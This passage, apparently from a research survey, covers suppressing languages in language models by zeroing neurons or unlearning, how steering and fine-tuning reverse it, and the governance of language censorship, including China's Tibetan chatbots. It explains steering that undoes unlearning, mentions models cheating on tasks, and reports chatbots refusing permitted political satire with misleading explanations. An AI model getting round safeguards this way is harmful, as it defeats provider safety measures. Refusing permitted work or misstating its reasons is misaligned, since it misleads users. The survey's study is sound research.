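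In a model with 800 million parameters, Roland and colleagues found that switching off a block resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. About half a million tokens of fine-tuning mostly undid MaxEnt, the method that had suppressed Korean most cleanly. With half the labels missing, the model without the block predicted the restricted text as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training, while the filtered model did as well as one 85 per cent of the way through. Switching off a block continued to perform about as well as filtering in models of up to five billion parameters, though the researchers trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes.

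A simpler method trains the model on filtered text and then teaches the missing subject to a detachable set of LoRA weights. It did nearly as well as GRAM when one subject was restored at a time, but GRAM did better when several were active at once. For a company that wants to restrict one language, the simpler method may be the easiest way to get versions of the model with and without that language, provided the set of added weights is large enough to learn a whole language.

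### Decisions that cannot wait

All these methods require the developer to choose the languages before training. If a provider later finds that its model leaks forbidden content in Kannada, as some of Skow and colleagues' models did, the provider would have to train a new one.

How the training text is divided into sources also matters. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) give each source its own random selection of neurons from a large pool, alongside a shared set that is always on. Information peculiar to one source tends to be stored in that source's neurons, while information common to many sources tends to be stored in the shared set. They trained a one-billion-parameter model with the Harry Potter books as a single source. With that source's neurons off, the model relearned the books no faster than a model that had never been trained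 on them.

If a developer used the same method but treated each web page as a separate source, Spanish grammar would presumably be stored in the shared neurons, because millions of pages contain it. To make Spanish removable, the developer would have to define all Spanish text as one source from the start. Ghosal and colleagues say that removing anything that doesn't match a predefined source is an open problem.

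No one has shown any of this in a leading commercial model. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient routing to models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, but they did so after the models' main training, to stop them cheating on tasks. Anthropic, which worked on GRAM, has not used it in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation survives the further training that turns a base model into a chat assistant.

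Even after a successful deletion, users could still supply what the model lacks. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to share this weakness with filtering. A user can paste in a document containing a dangerous fact, but supplying Spanish would take something like a grammar and a dictionary, which only a capable model could use. Running the question and the answer through a separate translation program would be much easier, and no change to the model's neurons can prevent that.

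## Reversing suppression through activations, without retraining

Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can change its activations as it runs without changing its weights. If this restores a lost ability, the model must still have contained it, unless the change itself supplied what was missing. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) tried this on two models that had unlearned facts and recovered much of the lost knowledge. Nobody seems to have tried it on a language suppressed by zeroing neurons, but other researchers have changed which language an intact model writes in by changing its activations.

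### Unlearning in five languages

Xiang and colleagues worked with Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They took their facts from TOFU, a set of 4,000 English questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and translated the set into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. German shares a script and a language family with English, Turkish shares only the script, Russian shares only the language family, and Chinese shares neither.

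The researchers fine-tuned a model on information about all the authors in one language, then made it unlearn two of those authors, also in one language. The main unlearning method trained the model to prefer replies such as "I'm not sure" to the right answer. Another model then judged whether each of the model's answers and the correct answer implied each other, which gave a score from 0 to 100. Its judgements matched human judgements 89 per cent of the time.

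The table shows how Qwen's score for the two authors changed when the researchers asked about them in the language used for teaching.

| Taught and tested in | Score before | Unlearned in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
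| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning almost always worked in the language the researchers applied it to, but its effect on facts taught in another language ranged from none to a loss of more than half the score. Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning spreads best between languages that share both script and family. The table supports a role for script more clearly, since unlearning in English did more damage to Turkish, which shares only its script with English, than to German, which shares both. They also conclude that unlearning spreads best from languages with plenty of training text, such as English and Chinese. The results fit this for English, but unlearning in Chinese had less effect than unlearning in German on facts taught in English, Russian or Turkish.

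Before unlearning, the model taught in Turkish scored only 11 when asked about the same authors in English. Unlearning in English therefore trained it to refuse questions it could rarely answer, yet its Turkish score fell by 55 points. The researchers suggest that the model could find the fact from an English question but could not put the answer into English.

They tested this by asking questions in one language and telling the model to answer in the language it was taught in. For a model taught in English and asked in German, this instruction raised the score by 61 points. A provider that blocks only a language's output would not block this method.

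When the researchers taught the facts in all five languages, unlearning in English alone left a score of 92 in Chinese and 78 in Russian. Unlearning in all five lowered the score to 1 or less in every language and reduced the score on the other authors by about one point. This result is cleaner than the 174-language study's result with six languages, but the researchers here targeted only two authors.

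### Late layers changed most

Xiang and colleagues compared the model's internal vectors for the same question before and after unlearning to see where it had taken effect. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, stayed very high through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and then dropped sharply. The vectors for different languages also remained about as well aligned with each other in the early and middle layers as before.

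This suggests that the model still processed the question normally and that unlearning mostly interfered with outputting the answer. But the measure is blunt, because even unrelated questions have highly similar vectors in these models. The researchers also note that similar vectors don't prove the model is using the same facts.

A second analysis plotted the vectors in two dimensions and found that, for Chinese questions, those from before and after unlearning had separated by layer 10. So "largely intact" is a fair description of the early and middle layers for most of the languages, but less so for Chinese. Unlearning also left the model's vectors about as far as before from those of the original model, which had never been taught the facts.

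### One direction brings back much of the knowledge

The steering experiment is stronger evidence, because it tests whether the unlearned model can still produce the facts.

The researchers needed a direction that represented unlearning in general and contained nothing about the two forgotten authors. They therefore took the model from before unlearning and made a copy of it unlearn some of the other authors. They ran both models on the same English questions about those authors and averaged the differences between their vectors at each layer. Averaging should largely cancel out whatever was particular to one question.

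Subtracting this direction while the original unlearned model ran restored about 50 per cent of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90 per cent in Gemma. Subtraction worked best in the middle and later layers. Although the direction came only from English questions, subtracting it also brought back facts in the other four languages.

As a control, the researchers made changes of the same size in random directions. These also restored the suppressed language a little, perhaps because any large disturbance partly disrupts the suppression, but the gains were much smaller and less consistent. The recovery therefore depended on the particular direction.

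The 50 and 90 per cent figures are upper bounds. Xiang and colleagues chose the strength of the intervention by how well it restored the forgotten facts, to estimate the worst possible leak. Someone who didn't already have the answers could not tune it that way and would probably recover less. The test was also small, with 40 questions per language, 20 for each of two authors.

Another reason for caution is that the main unlearning method taught the model to refuse. Much of the direction may represent refusing, in which case subtracting it stops the model from saying that it doesn't know. The researchers repeated the test on Gemma with two methods that lower the probability of the right answer without training refusals, and on Qwen with a direction taken from Chinese questions. The table gives the best recovery in each language.

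| Model and unlearning method | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained refusals, direction from Chinese | 68% | 50% | 42% | 38% | 56% |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 56% | 81% | 42% | 62% | 52% |
| Gemma, negative preference optimisation | 69% | 63% | 58% | 66% | 51% |

Recovery in Gemma was lower without the refusals, so the refusals probably explain part of the 90 per cent. But half or more of the knowledge still came back in most cases. A direction averaged over questions about other people could not have supplied those answers, so the unlearned models must have still contained them.

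The experiment is weaker evidence about languages. The models had lost only a few facts, learned in a short round of fine-tuning, and the researchers caution that facts from a model's main training may behave differently. The suppression also came from training, which had shifted the model's vectors in a consistent way that steering could cancel. Zeroing neurons removes their contributions from the model's running sum, so reversing it would mean putting those contributions back.

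### Changing an intact model's language

There is better evidence that changing activations can control which language a model writes. Tang and colleagues tested this with the same Llama 2 70B neurons that they set to zero in their other tests. The unmodified model often replied in the wrong language, so they raised the activations of the neurons for the wanted language to their usual average in that language. The share of replies in the right language rose from 40 to 99 per cent for Indonesian, from 60 to 97 per cent for Vietnamese and from 87 to 99 per cent for Chinese. French had the lowest final share, at 90 per cent. The quality scores that GPT-4 gave the replies rose slightly in five of the six languages and fell slightly in Vietnamese.

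They also print one reply the model gave after they zeroed its Spanish neurons and raised its Chinese ones. Asked in Spanish how to manage time better, the model answered in fluent Chinese, except for the opening word, which was the English "Time".

The neurons in these tests were intact but not active enough. Raising the activation of a neuron that a provider has deleted may do nothing. If the provider deleted it by setting its output direction vᵢ to zero in the weight file, its contribution aᵢvᵢ is zero however large the activation aᵢ is.

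Steering could still put back part of what was lost, because it adds a vector to the sum directly. Suppose a provider has zeroed a set of neurons in one layer, and let āᵢ be each neuron's average activation in the suppressed language. The missing contribution can be split in two:

Σ aᵢvᵢ = Σ āᵢvᵢ + Σ (aᵢ − āᵢ)vᵢ

A fixed steering vector could replace the average part, which is the same for every token, but not the remainder, which changes from token to token. If the neurons mainly make the model write in Korean, restoring the average part may be enough to bring Korean back. If they also influence which Korean words it uses, the restored text would be flawed. This is a derivation rather than an experimental result, and it ignores how later layers respond to the change.

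Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) went further in shifting the language a model uses by default. Their method, Neural FOXP2, changes a small set of autoencoder features in some early and middle layers of Llama 3 8B, strengthening those linked to Hindi or Spanish and weakening the model's tendency to use English. They measure how far a language has become the default with a score that combines the probabilities of tokens in that language with the output of a language detector, over the first few tokens of a reply.

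| Change to the model | Hindi score | Spanish score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Same number of random features | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Same method in other layers | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Neural FOXP2 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Performance on other tasks hardly changed. The random features had little effect, so the choice of features mattered. Surprisingly, asking for Hindi in the prompt scored only 0.38, and the score may be a poor guide to how often a user would get a reply in Hindi. It also doesn't measure the quality of the Hindi, a limitation that Saha and colleagues acknowledge.

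They describe the method as making better use of a language the model already knows, and say that it cannot create an ability the model lacks. A successful shift to Hindi is therefore evidence that Llama 3 already knew Hindi, which was not in doubt. Attempting the same shift after deleting the Hindi neurons would be more informative.

Qian and Scherrer had no success with sparse features. In Gemma 3 4B, copying or adding a full vector moved 76 to 97 per cent of outputs into English, but the share was only 0 to 5 per cent when they changed just the three to seven features per layer that they had checked by hand. They changed one layer at a time and only the last token of the prompt, which may explain why their results differ from those of Neural FOXP2, which changes several layers together. Results also vary with the test. Language forcing with whole lists of neurons reached the chosen language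 at most 55 per cent of the time.

### What patching can and cannot prove

Activation patching seems like an obvious way to test a model whose language neurons have been set to zero. Researchers would run an intact copy of the model on a Korean prompt, copy its activations into the modified model one layer at a time, and see at which layers this restored the Korean output.

Patching gives more specific information than zeroing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Zeroing an activation disturbs everything the model uses it for. Patching in activations from the Italian version of the prompt changes the language but keeps the landmark, and patching from a prompt about the Louvre does the reverse.

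Finding where an ability returns does not establish whether it had gone, as an experiment in *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on all the authors in TOFU and another on 95 per cent of them. The second copy was never trained on the remaining authors, so it could not have contained suppressed facts about them. It still got 61 per cent of the tokens right when predicting answers about those authors token by token, presumably because much of an answer follows from the question and ordinary grammar.

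Kim and colleagues then copied a single vector at each step from the model that had learned the facts, and accuracy rose to 100 per cent. The intact model had already determined the next token by that layer, so the other model only had to convert the vector into a word. If the same test had been run on a model that was supposed to have unlearned the facts about the authors, the result would have looked like proof that it still contained them.

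When neurons have been zeroed, part of the test's result is certain in advance. Suppose all the zeroed neurons are in layers 17 to 28 of a 32-layer model. Given the same text, the damaged and intact models compute identical vectors up to layer 16, so copying those vectors from the intact model into the damaged one changes nothing. The two models also have the same weights from layer 29 onwards. Copying the intact model's layer 28 output for every token must therefore reproduce its final output exactly, even if the zeroed neurons had held all of the model's information about Korean.

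Researchers can learn something new only from the layers in between, such as which deletions did most of the damage. *Weight Patching* (2026), which covers patching between a specialised model and its base model, similarly treats the method as a way to find where information takes effect while a model runs.

A failed patch is also weak evidence that a model can't write a language. Qian and Scherrer took vectors from runs in which Gemma was translating into Russian and inserted them into runs in which it was translating into Ukrainian. At most 8 per cent of the outputs switched to Russian, although Gemma can write it. The figure was 12 per cent for Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish. They replaced only the vector for the last token of the prompt, and they warn that other positions may carry the missing signal.

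Lee, Kim and Jo reverse the direction of the patch when they score the depth of unlearning. This is a better test of removal, because the information then has to come from the suspect model.

No one appears to have published a study that patches activations into a model after deactivating its language-specific neurons. The closest work patches activations between runs of one intact model, as Qian and Scherrer did. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) also did this, copying activations from English prompts into runs on the same prompts in other languages to find out whether the model was failing to build an equivalent internal representation.

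Steering with one fixed vector would give stronger evidence that a model kept its Korean than patching in activations from an intact copy. In patching, the intact model supplies a new vector at each step, and that vector can contain the next Korean word. A fixed vector can push the model toward writing Korean, but it can't hold the vocabulary and grammar of a whole language. If a model with deleted Korean neurons wrote good Korean with this steering, most of its Korean must have survived outside those neurons. If it didn't, the Korean might be gone, or the researchers might have picked the wrong vector.

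### What access each method needs

These methods also differ in who could use them to get around a restriction.

| Method | Access needed | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a mask | Control of the software that runs the model | Nothing about removal, since the weights never changed |
| Patching from an intact copy | Activations of both the suppressed model and the copy | Where the ability was blocked |
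| Steering | Activations of the suppressed model, and a suitable direction | That the model kept whatever the direction could not supply |

Patching is of little use to someone who has downloaded a suppressed model, because it requires an intact copy, which they could simply use instead. It is useful to researchers and to providers who want to know where a suppression acts.

Steering is the more realistic concern, but the five-language study probably overstates how easy it would be. Xiang and colleagues describe an attacker who can change the unlearned model's activations and knows what kind of material was removed. Calculating their steering direction also required the model from before unlearning, and an attacker with that model could have got the facts from it directly. They did not test whether a direction found without that model would work as well.

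A direction may be easier to find for a suppressed language. A model that no longer writes Korean may still represent Korean text differently from English text when it reads it. The difference between those representations could serve as the direction, without an intact copy of the model. It is unknown whether adding this direction would restore usable Korean.

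## Governance: minority languages, censorship and public weights

A company might deactivate a language's neurons to keep its chatbot to the languages it has tested. A government that wants a minority to use the majority language in daily life could deactivate the same neurons to stop the model from replying in the minority's language. The edited model would behave the same way in both cases.

Suppressing a language does more harm when its speakers have few other services to use. If one service suppresses Spanish, a Spanish speaker can switch to another. Speakers of Tibetan or Uyghur have few alternatives, and those who don't read a larger language well may be left with none.

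### No documented case, but little chance of finding one

There is no public record of a government or company suppressing a language by deactivating neurons. The closest corporate case is probably Google withholding unsupported languages in Gemini, but nothing suggests that Google changed any neurons or had a political reason.

The lack of a record proves little, because almost nobody is in a position to keep one. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (Asare-Kyei, 2026) describes an attempt to find out how governments pressure AI companies. Asare-Kyei sits on the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to advise on difficult content decisions. The board sent freedom-of-information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. It asked whether they had contacted AI companies to obtain users' prompts or the models'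 responses, or to make models produce, withhold or favour particular content.

Fifteen agencies replied, and none supplied the information. Most said they held no such information or had no relevant policy. London's Metropolitan Police would not confirm or deny holding some of it, and India's Election Commission cited commercial confidence.

Some of these agencies may have had nothing to report. But the board chose countries with accessible and timely procedures for such requests, which excluded many of the governments most likely to suppress a minority's language. Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests for user data they receive, but Asare-Kyei found almost no information about the substance of their dealings with governments.

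### China builds models that can read minority languages

The clearest evidence of a state using language models to control what minorities say comes from China, where the state is adding languages to its systems. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute think tank, found that the government is developing systems to monitor public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and is already testing some of them.

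China's online censorship relies heavily on language models, but those models work in Chinese and can't filter posts in minority languages. The state pays to fix this because companies have little commercial reason to do so. By official figures, Uyghurs make up 12 million of China's 1.4 billion people, Tibetans and Mongolians 6 million each, and ethnic Koreans 1.7 million. Some members of these groups can't speak or read their group's language.

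The main example is a national laboratory for "ethnic language intelligent analysis and security governance", which the Ministry of Education set up in 2023 at Minzu University of China in Beijing. Its website describes collecting text, pictures, emoticons and videos from social networks, analysing their sentiment and flagging sensitive material. The laboratory aims to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would give officials early warnings and help them make decisions.

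The laboratory says that people with "ulterior motives" spread false information online to undermine ethnic unity, that this can escalate into serious incidents, and that monitoring helps keep the country stable. It also wants to use the system in countries along the Belt and Road, China's programme of investment and construction abroad. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey, so the monitoring could extend to people outside China.

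These statements are good evidence of the laboratory's intentions but weaker evidence of what it has built. The website describes the complete platform as a future goal, and Ryan and colleagues call their evidence partial. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for their report. The same technology has ordinary uses. In 2019 and 2020, a state bureau developed speech recognition and translation for seven minority languages, which an official praised for building "bridges for communication".

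Commercial models are weak in these languages, which also makes deliberate suppression hard to detect. Someone who finds that a chatbot writes poor Uyghur can't tell from its replies whether the company suppressed the language or never trained the model properly on it. An open-weight model, unlike a hosted service, would let them look for rows of zeros in the weights, or fine-tune the model on Uyghur and see whether it learns much faster than similar models do.

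### DeepZang and the approved Tibetan chatbot

China also builds models for minorities to use. Xinhua's *Tibetan large language foundation model launched in Lhasa* (2025) describes SunshineGLM, which researchers at Xizang University (Xizang is China's official name for Tibet) trained on about 28.8 billion tokens of Tibetan. In March 2026, the Lhasa company Choknor released DeepZang, an app that chats, translates and transcribes speech. A state laboratory under Qinghai Normal University introduced Zeta a month later. *Beijing unveils Tibetan-language AI model that supports three dialects* (Nyima and Daqiong, 2026) presents Zeta as part of a national effort to develop AI for ethnic languages.

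In the Chinese account, DeepZang helps Tibetan to survive. Xinhua's *Tibetan large language model DeepZang unveiled in China* (2026) quotes the company's founder, Tenzin Norbu, as saying that "ethnic minority languages now have their own voice in the age of AI". *DeepZang, first AI model in Tibetan language, unveiled* (Guo and Nyima, 2026) reports agreements with China Mobile and an insurer, whose local manager hopes the model will help staff serve Tibetan farmers and herders.

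The company has also stated a political purpose. Its chairman wants to prevent "the dissemination of distorted ideologies and values", according to the state-run Global Times, as cited in Tibetan Review's *China launches 'World's first Tibetan large language model'* (2026).

The International Campaign for Tibet, an advocacy group, examined DeepZang's answers to questions in Tibetan. When asked whether Tibet had historically been part of China, DeepZang answered that it had been since ancient times. Its answer about the Dalai Lama gave a history of the title and then called the present holder a hypocrite in a religious mask. Questions about the Tibetan national anthem, Tibetan political history and protests by self-immolation produced only a reminder to ask about "legally compliant content".

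The group printed a selection of exchanges, so it is unclear how often DeepZang answers this way. But the answers fit the chairman's stated aim and Chinese law. According to Xinhua, DeepZang was the first Tibetan model to complete the national registration for generative AI. Ryan and colleagues describe registration as part of an advance approval system that keeps politically unacceptable models from the public. A national standard also requires providers to test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. A Tibetan chatbot that discussed independence freely would be unlikely to pass.

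Tibetans disagree about the result. In *DeepZang, Monlam Think, and the Future of Tibetan AI*, Passang (2026) calls the model "welcome and necessary" on its face, although the commentary's title refers to a "struggle for digital freedom". Users quoted by the International Campaign for Tibet and by Guo and Nyima complained about practical problems such as paywalls, slow replies and bad translations.

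Monlam AI, which a Tibetan monk's research centre in India has run since 2023, also handles Tibetan. The International Campaign for Tibet reports that China has banned access to it. If so, Tibetans in China can use only government-approved AI in their own language.

### When a censor would build and when it would remove

A government that wants to control what a minority reads and writes has more to gain from an approved model in the minority's language than from blocking that language. Suppressing Tibetan in a chatbot doesn't affect what Tibetans write to each other, and monitoring those messages requires a system that understands Tibetan. Suppression would also push users towards foreign models that the government doesn't control. DeepZang, an approved Tibetan-language model, gives them a reason not to switch and presents the official history of Tibet in Tibetan.

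Removing a language from a model would suit a government that wants people to stop using that language. A chatbot that answered Tibetan questions in Chinese would nudge Tibetans towards Chinese with every answer. Ryan and colleagues say that Chinese policy has reduced or ended teaching in minority languages in schools, so both aims can exist in one country.

A government could give the police a model that reads Uyghur and the public one that won't write it. In small models, selective gradient masking can already produce versions with and without an ability from one training run. There is no evidence that China or anyone else has used it for this purpose.

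### Restrictions that reach users without notice

A restriction can also affect people who live far from the government that would want it. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. The researchers asked about leaders and institutions in five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). They sent every request in English from Australia, repeated each one five times and turned off the cloud companies' additional content filters. The table shows how often the models refused, across 13,524 responses.

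| Request | Places that don't enforce such laws | Places that do |
|---|---|---|
| Write a protest flyer or a satirical limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Give an opinion of a leader or institution | 41% | 41% |
| Justify violence or depict it in satire | 94% | 92% |

The models' explanations were often misleading. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer against Turkey's president on the grounds that it couldn't target the leader of any country. But it wrote one against Donald Trump and one against King Charles every time the researchers asked.

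The study does not show that any government requested these refusals, and the board says it can't determine their cause. Many of the refusals mentioned danger to protesters, and that danger is greater in Saudi Arabia than in Chile regardless of what the models' developers intended. Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, so laws against criticism can't be the whole explanation. This exception matters because each group has only five places.

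The board tested English only, so its results are not direct evidence about switched-off languages. But they show how a restriction inside a model can carry over unannounced into other companies' products. A developer who builds an app on a model with Uyghur switched off would probably not notice unless someone tested the app in Uyghur.

The fallback language may affect what users learn as well. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026), a news report on the board's study, also covers research that American academics published in *Nature* in May. When they asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy, it said in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on how you define democracy. The academics attribute such differences to training text that governments have influenced, but found no evidence that any government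 had deliberately tried to change the chatbots' answers. A Tibetan speaker who had to use Chinese because a company had disabled Tibetan in its model could therefore get different answers about politics, even if nobody intended that.

### Arguments about unlearning and censorship

Floridi (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, distinguishes deleting information, which makes it unavailable, from blocking it, which makes it inaccessible though it still exists. A European court required blocking in 2014 when it ruled that people could have certain results about them removed from Google searches, because the pages themselves stayed online. The British data regulator required deletion when it ordered Cambridge Analytica to erase its data.

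Floridi hopes that unlearning will make it possible to delete information from AI models, where blocking had seemed the only practical choice, but warns that autocrats could turn it into "a powerful tool for censorship", because someone has to decide which information is undesirable. Getting around a block restores access to a website, but it would not bring back a fact that a model has truly lost.

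That warning assumes that unlearning works. The Korean experiments and the five-language study of invented authors suggest that most current methods leave much of what they target in the model, so a censor who used them on an open-weight model would come closer to blocking the language than removing it. The distinction hardly matters to users of a hosted service, because they can't access the language in either case.

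Floridi also expects blocking to be the biggest competitor to unlearning, because it is cheap and easy to reverse. The same probably applies to languages, since a government that can order a company to block Tibetan text has little need for anyone to find and deactivate a model's Tibetan neurons.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, warn lawmakers not to treat removing information from a model as interchangeable with suppressing its outputs. They use "removal" to mean retraining the model without particular pieces of data, or doing something mathematically close to that. Removal doesn't work on general patterns that a model has learned from many sources, and a language is a very general pattern.

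They give the example of an image generator trained without unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw something like him, because its training data included people's holiday photographs from Disney World. A developer who removed every Spanish document would have a similar problem, because some English documents contain Spanish sentences.

The wording of a rule could affect what a company has to do. If a regulator ordered it to "remove" a language, it might have to retrain the model from scratch, but a detector might be enough if the order were only to stop output in that language. Bogen and colleagues expect regulators who ask for suppression in privacy cases to judge whether the company made a reasonable effort, including how hard it is to extract the suppressed material. That standard seems sensible for languages too, though it wouldn't settle how difficult extraction must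 be.

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on dual-use knowledge, which can help or harm depending on who uses it. Its examples come from biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Knowledge of software vulnerabilities, for instance, helps attackers but also helps a model recognise and avoid unsafe code, so removing it can create gaps in the model's safeguards.

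Nearly everything people do with a language is harmless, so suppressing one mostly blocks harmless uses. It can also make the model less safe, because a model that reads Kannada badly may fail to recognise a dangerous request in Kannada. This would be safe if the model could no longer answer such requests at all, but deactivation usually leaves some of the language working. The model could then understand a dangerous request well enough to help with it, but not well enough to recognise that it should refuse. Nobody has tested how often this happens.

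Barez and colleagues also see relearning as a problem for open models and for hosted models that customers can fine-tune.

### Who gains when suppression is reversible

If people can restore a suppressed language, suppression isn't a reliable way for a provider to ensure safety or for a censor to keep the language out of use. Who benefits depends on how people access the model.

| Access to the model | Someone looking for forbidden content | A speaker of the closed language |
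|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Can ask in another language or try to get around a weak suppression | Can't restore the language, and may not know that anyone closed it |
| Hosted service with fine-tuning | May be able to restore the language, unless the host checks the training text | The same, if they can pay and know how |
| Open weights | Can probably restore the language by fine-tuning | Can use a copy that someone has restored, if they can find and run it |

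When a model's weights are public, suppressing a language is less reliable as a safety measure than as censorship. A safety measure can fail because of one capable attacker. Defeating a censor requires someone to restore the language well enough for everyday use, and ordinary speakers must be able to get the restored model. One skilled volunteer could restore the language for everyone, but a government that blocks foreign AI services could block the restored model too.

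Restoring a language is also easiest for those who need it least. Korean has plenty of text online, and South Korea has a large software industry. A Tibetan group in exile would have a harder time. There is enough Tibetan text, since SunshineGLM's collection has 28.8 billion tokens, nearly 300 times the most that Gurgurov and colleagues used for any of their 12 small languages. But a university in Lhasa assembled that collection, and exiles may not have access to it. Exiles have still built a Tibetan system, Monlam AI, but that is little evidence of what speakers of smaller languages could do.

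The censor has the advantage on a hosted service because users can't inspect the weights or retrain the model, and they could easily mistake a deliberate restriction for poor quality. A separate translation program would help a Basque speaker, but it would be less useful for languages that such programs translate badly.

The provider's safety claim is stronger on a hosted service, since the host controls the model. Even there, people who want the forbidden content can usually ask in another language. Suppression can therefore block ordinary speakers who know only the suppressed language more effectively than it blocks the people it is meant to stop.

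### What the law says

International law sets fairly clear limits on how governments can restrict the use of a language. Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bars states from denying members of linguistic minorities the right to use their own language with other members of their group. Article 26 prohibits discrimination on grounds that include language, and Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information.

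In 1993 the UN Human Rights Committee considered a Quebec law that banned English on outdoor commercial signs. It decided that a state may choose its official languages but may not stop people from expressing themselves in a language of their choice outside public life, so Canada had violated Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 27, which protects minorities, did not apply because English speakers are not a minority in Canada as a whole. A government that ordered companies to disable a language in their chatbots would face a similar objection, though a court would first have to decide how far a chatbot's output counts as its users' expression or as information they have a right to receive.

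The covenant has little force in some countries where it would matter most. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, and France has declared that Article 27 does not apply to it. China has, however, ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which gives minority children the right to use their own language, and its constitution promises every ethnic group the freedom to use and develop its language.

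Companies have fewer obligations than states, and no treaty requires a business to offer a chatbot in Basque. The Human Rights Committee has said that states must protect minorities against the acts of private parties as well as those of the state itself, but each state decides how. The Oversight Board relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding. Under them, companies should respect rights and look for ways to honour them when governments make conflicting demands.

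The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on language, but it mainly binds EU institutions and member states applying EU law. A separate EU directive bans ethnic discrimination in access to goods and services. A company that disables a minority's language in its model without good justification could be committing indirect discrimination under that directive. It would have a reasonable defence if it had never tested the language, but a weaker one if it withdrew a working language because a government asked.

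The rules on disclosure are also incomplete. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on those models about their capabilities and limitations. A deliberately suppressed language seems to be a limitation, but the Act doesn't say so, and the duty doesn't extend to users. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

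According to *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026), the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments in July on a proposed statement about companies that train models to "surreptitiously" distort factual answers for ideological reasons. The statement would probably not cover a company that secretly disabled a language in its model, because a model that won't write Tibetan isn't distorting a factual answer.

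Only developers of the most powerful models face anything like a requirement that safeguards survive retraining. The AI Act obliges them to assess and reduce systemic risks. Under a code of practice that they can sign to help show compliance, safety measures should withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and developers should consider how they will release the model.

Suppose a developer suppressed a language because the model gave instructions for biological weapons in it, and then released the weights. Deactivating neurons would be a poor way to meet this standard, because fine-tuning would probably restore the language. The standard would not apply to a language suppressed for commercial reasons.

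A safeguard strong enough to stop attackers from restoring a model's knowledge of dangerous biology might also stop Uyghur speakers from restoring its Uyghur. Durable safeguards are still worth pursuing because some knowledge is seriously dangerous, but developers should be more careful about applying them to a language, since a mistake or an abuse would be harder to undo.

### Duties a provider could reasonably have

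Disclosure is the easiest duty to justify. A provider could publish a list of the languages it has suppressed, with the reason for each. The Oversight Board already recommends that companies tell users when a legal restriction, company policy or government pressure has influenced a refusal, and name the jurisdiction concerned. The service could also show a short notice in the suppressed language, written in advance by a person so the model wouldn't need to produce it.

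The list would reveal little to attackers looking for weak safeguards, because anyone can discover that a language is closed by typing in it, and the notice doesn't need to describe the forbidden content that led to the closure. A more serious problem is that a government that wants to suppress a language could forbid the notice. The absence of a notice would then not show that a language was still open, although companies could still publish figures for the requests they are allowed to discuss.

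Testing for relearning is harder to require, because a full test needs an expensive comparison model that never learned the language. A more practical rule would depend on what the provider claims. A company that says it has disabled Korean on its own service would only need to show that the service doesn't reply in Korean. A company that releases a model and says it has removed Korean should at least report how much Korean text and computing time were needed to restore it. If the company has no comparison model, it should describe Korean as suppressed rather than removed.

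The test should also cover romanised text, related languages and correct answers in a fallback language. Otherwise a provider could pass by suppressing only a writing system. A third party should be able to repeat the test, which is easy with open weights but requires special access for a hosted model.

Speakers of a language could tell a provider which dialects and scripts to test, whether damaged output is still readable, and whether they would prefer a poor service with a warning to no service. A provider can't consult speakers of every language it has never supported, so a duty to consult makes most sense when it plans to withdraw support for a language that already works.

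It is difficult to decide who should represent a language's speakers. DeepZang's founder, an exile research centre and an advocacy group abroad could all claim to serve Tibetan, but they would give very different advice about what a Tibetan chatbot should do. If a government chose whom the company consulted, the company could meet its duty to consult while hearing only from people who approved of the restriction. Publishing the names of those consulted, along with any objections, would at least let other speakers challenge the decision.
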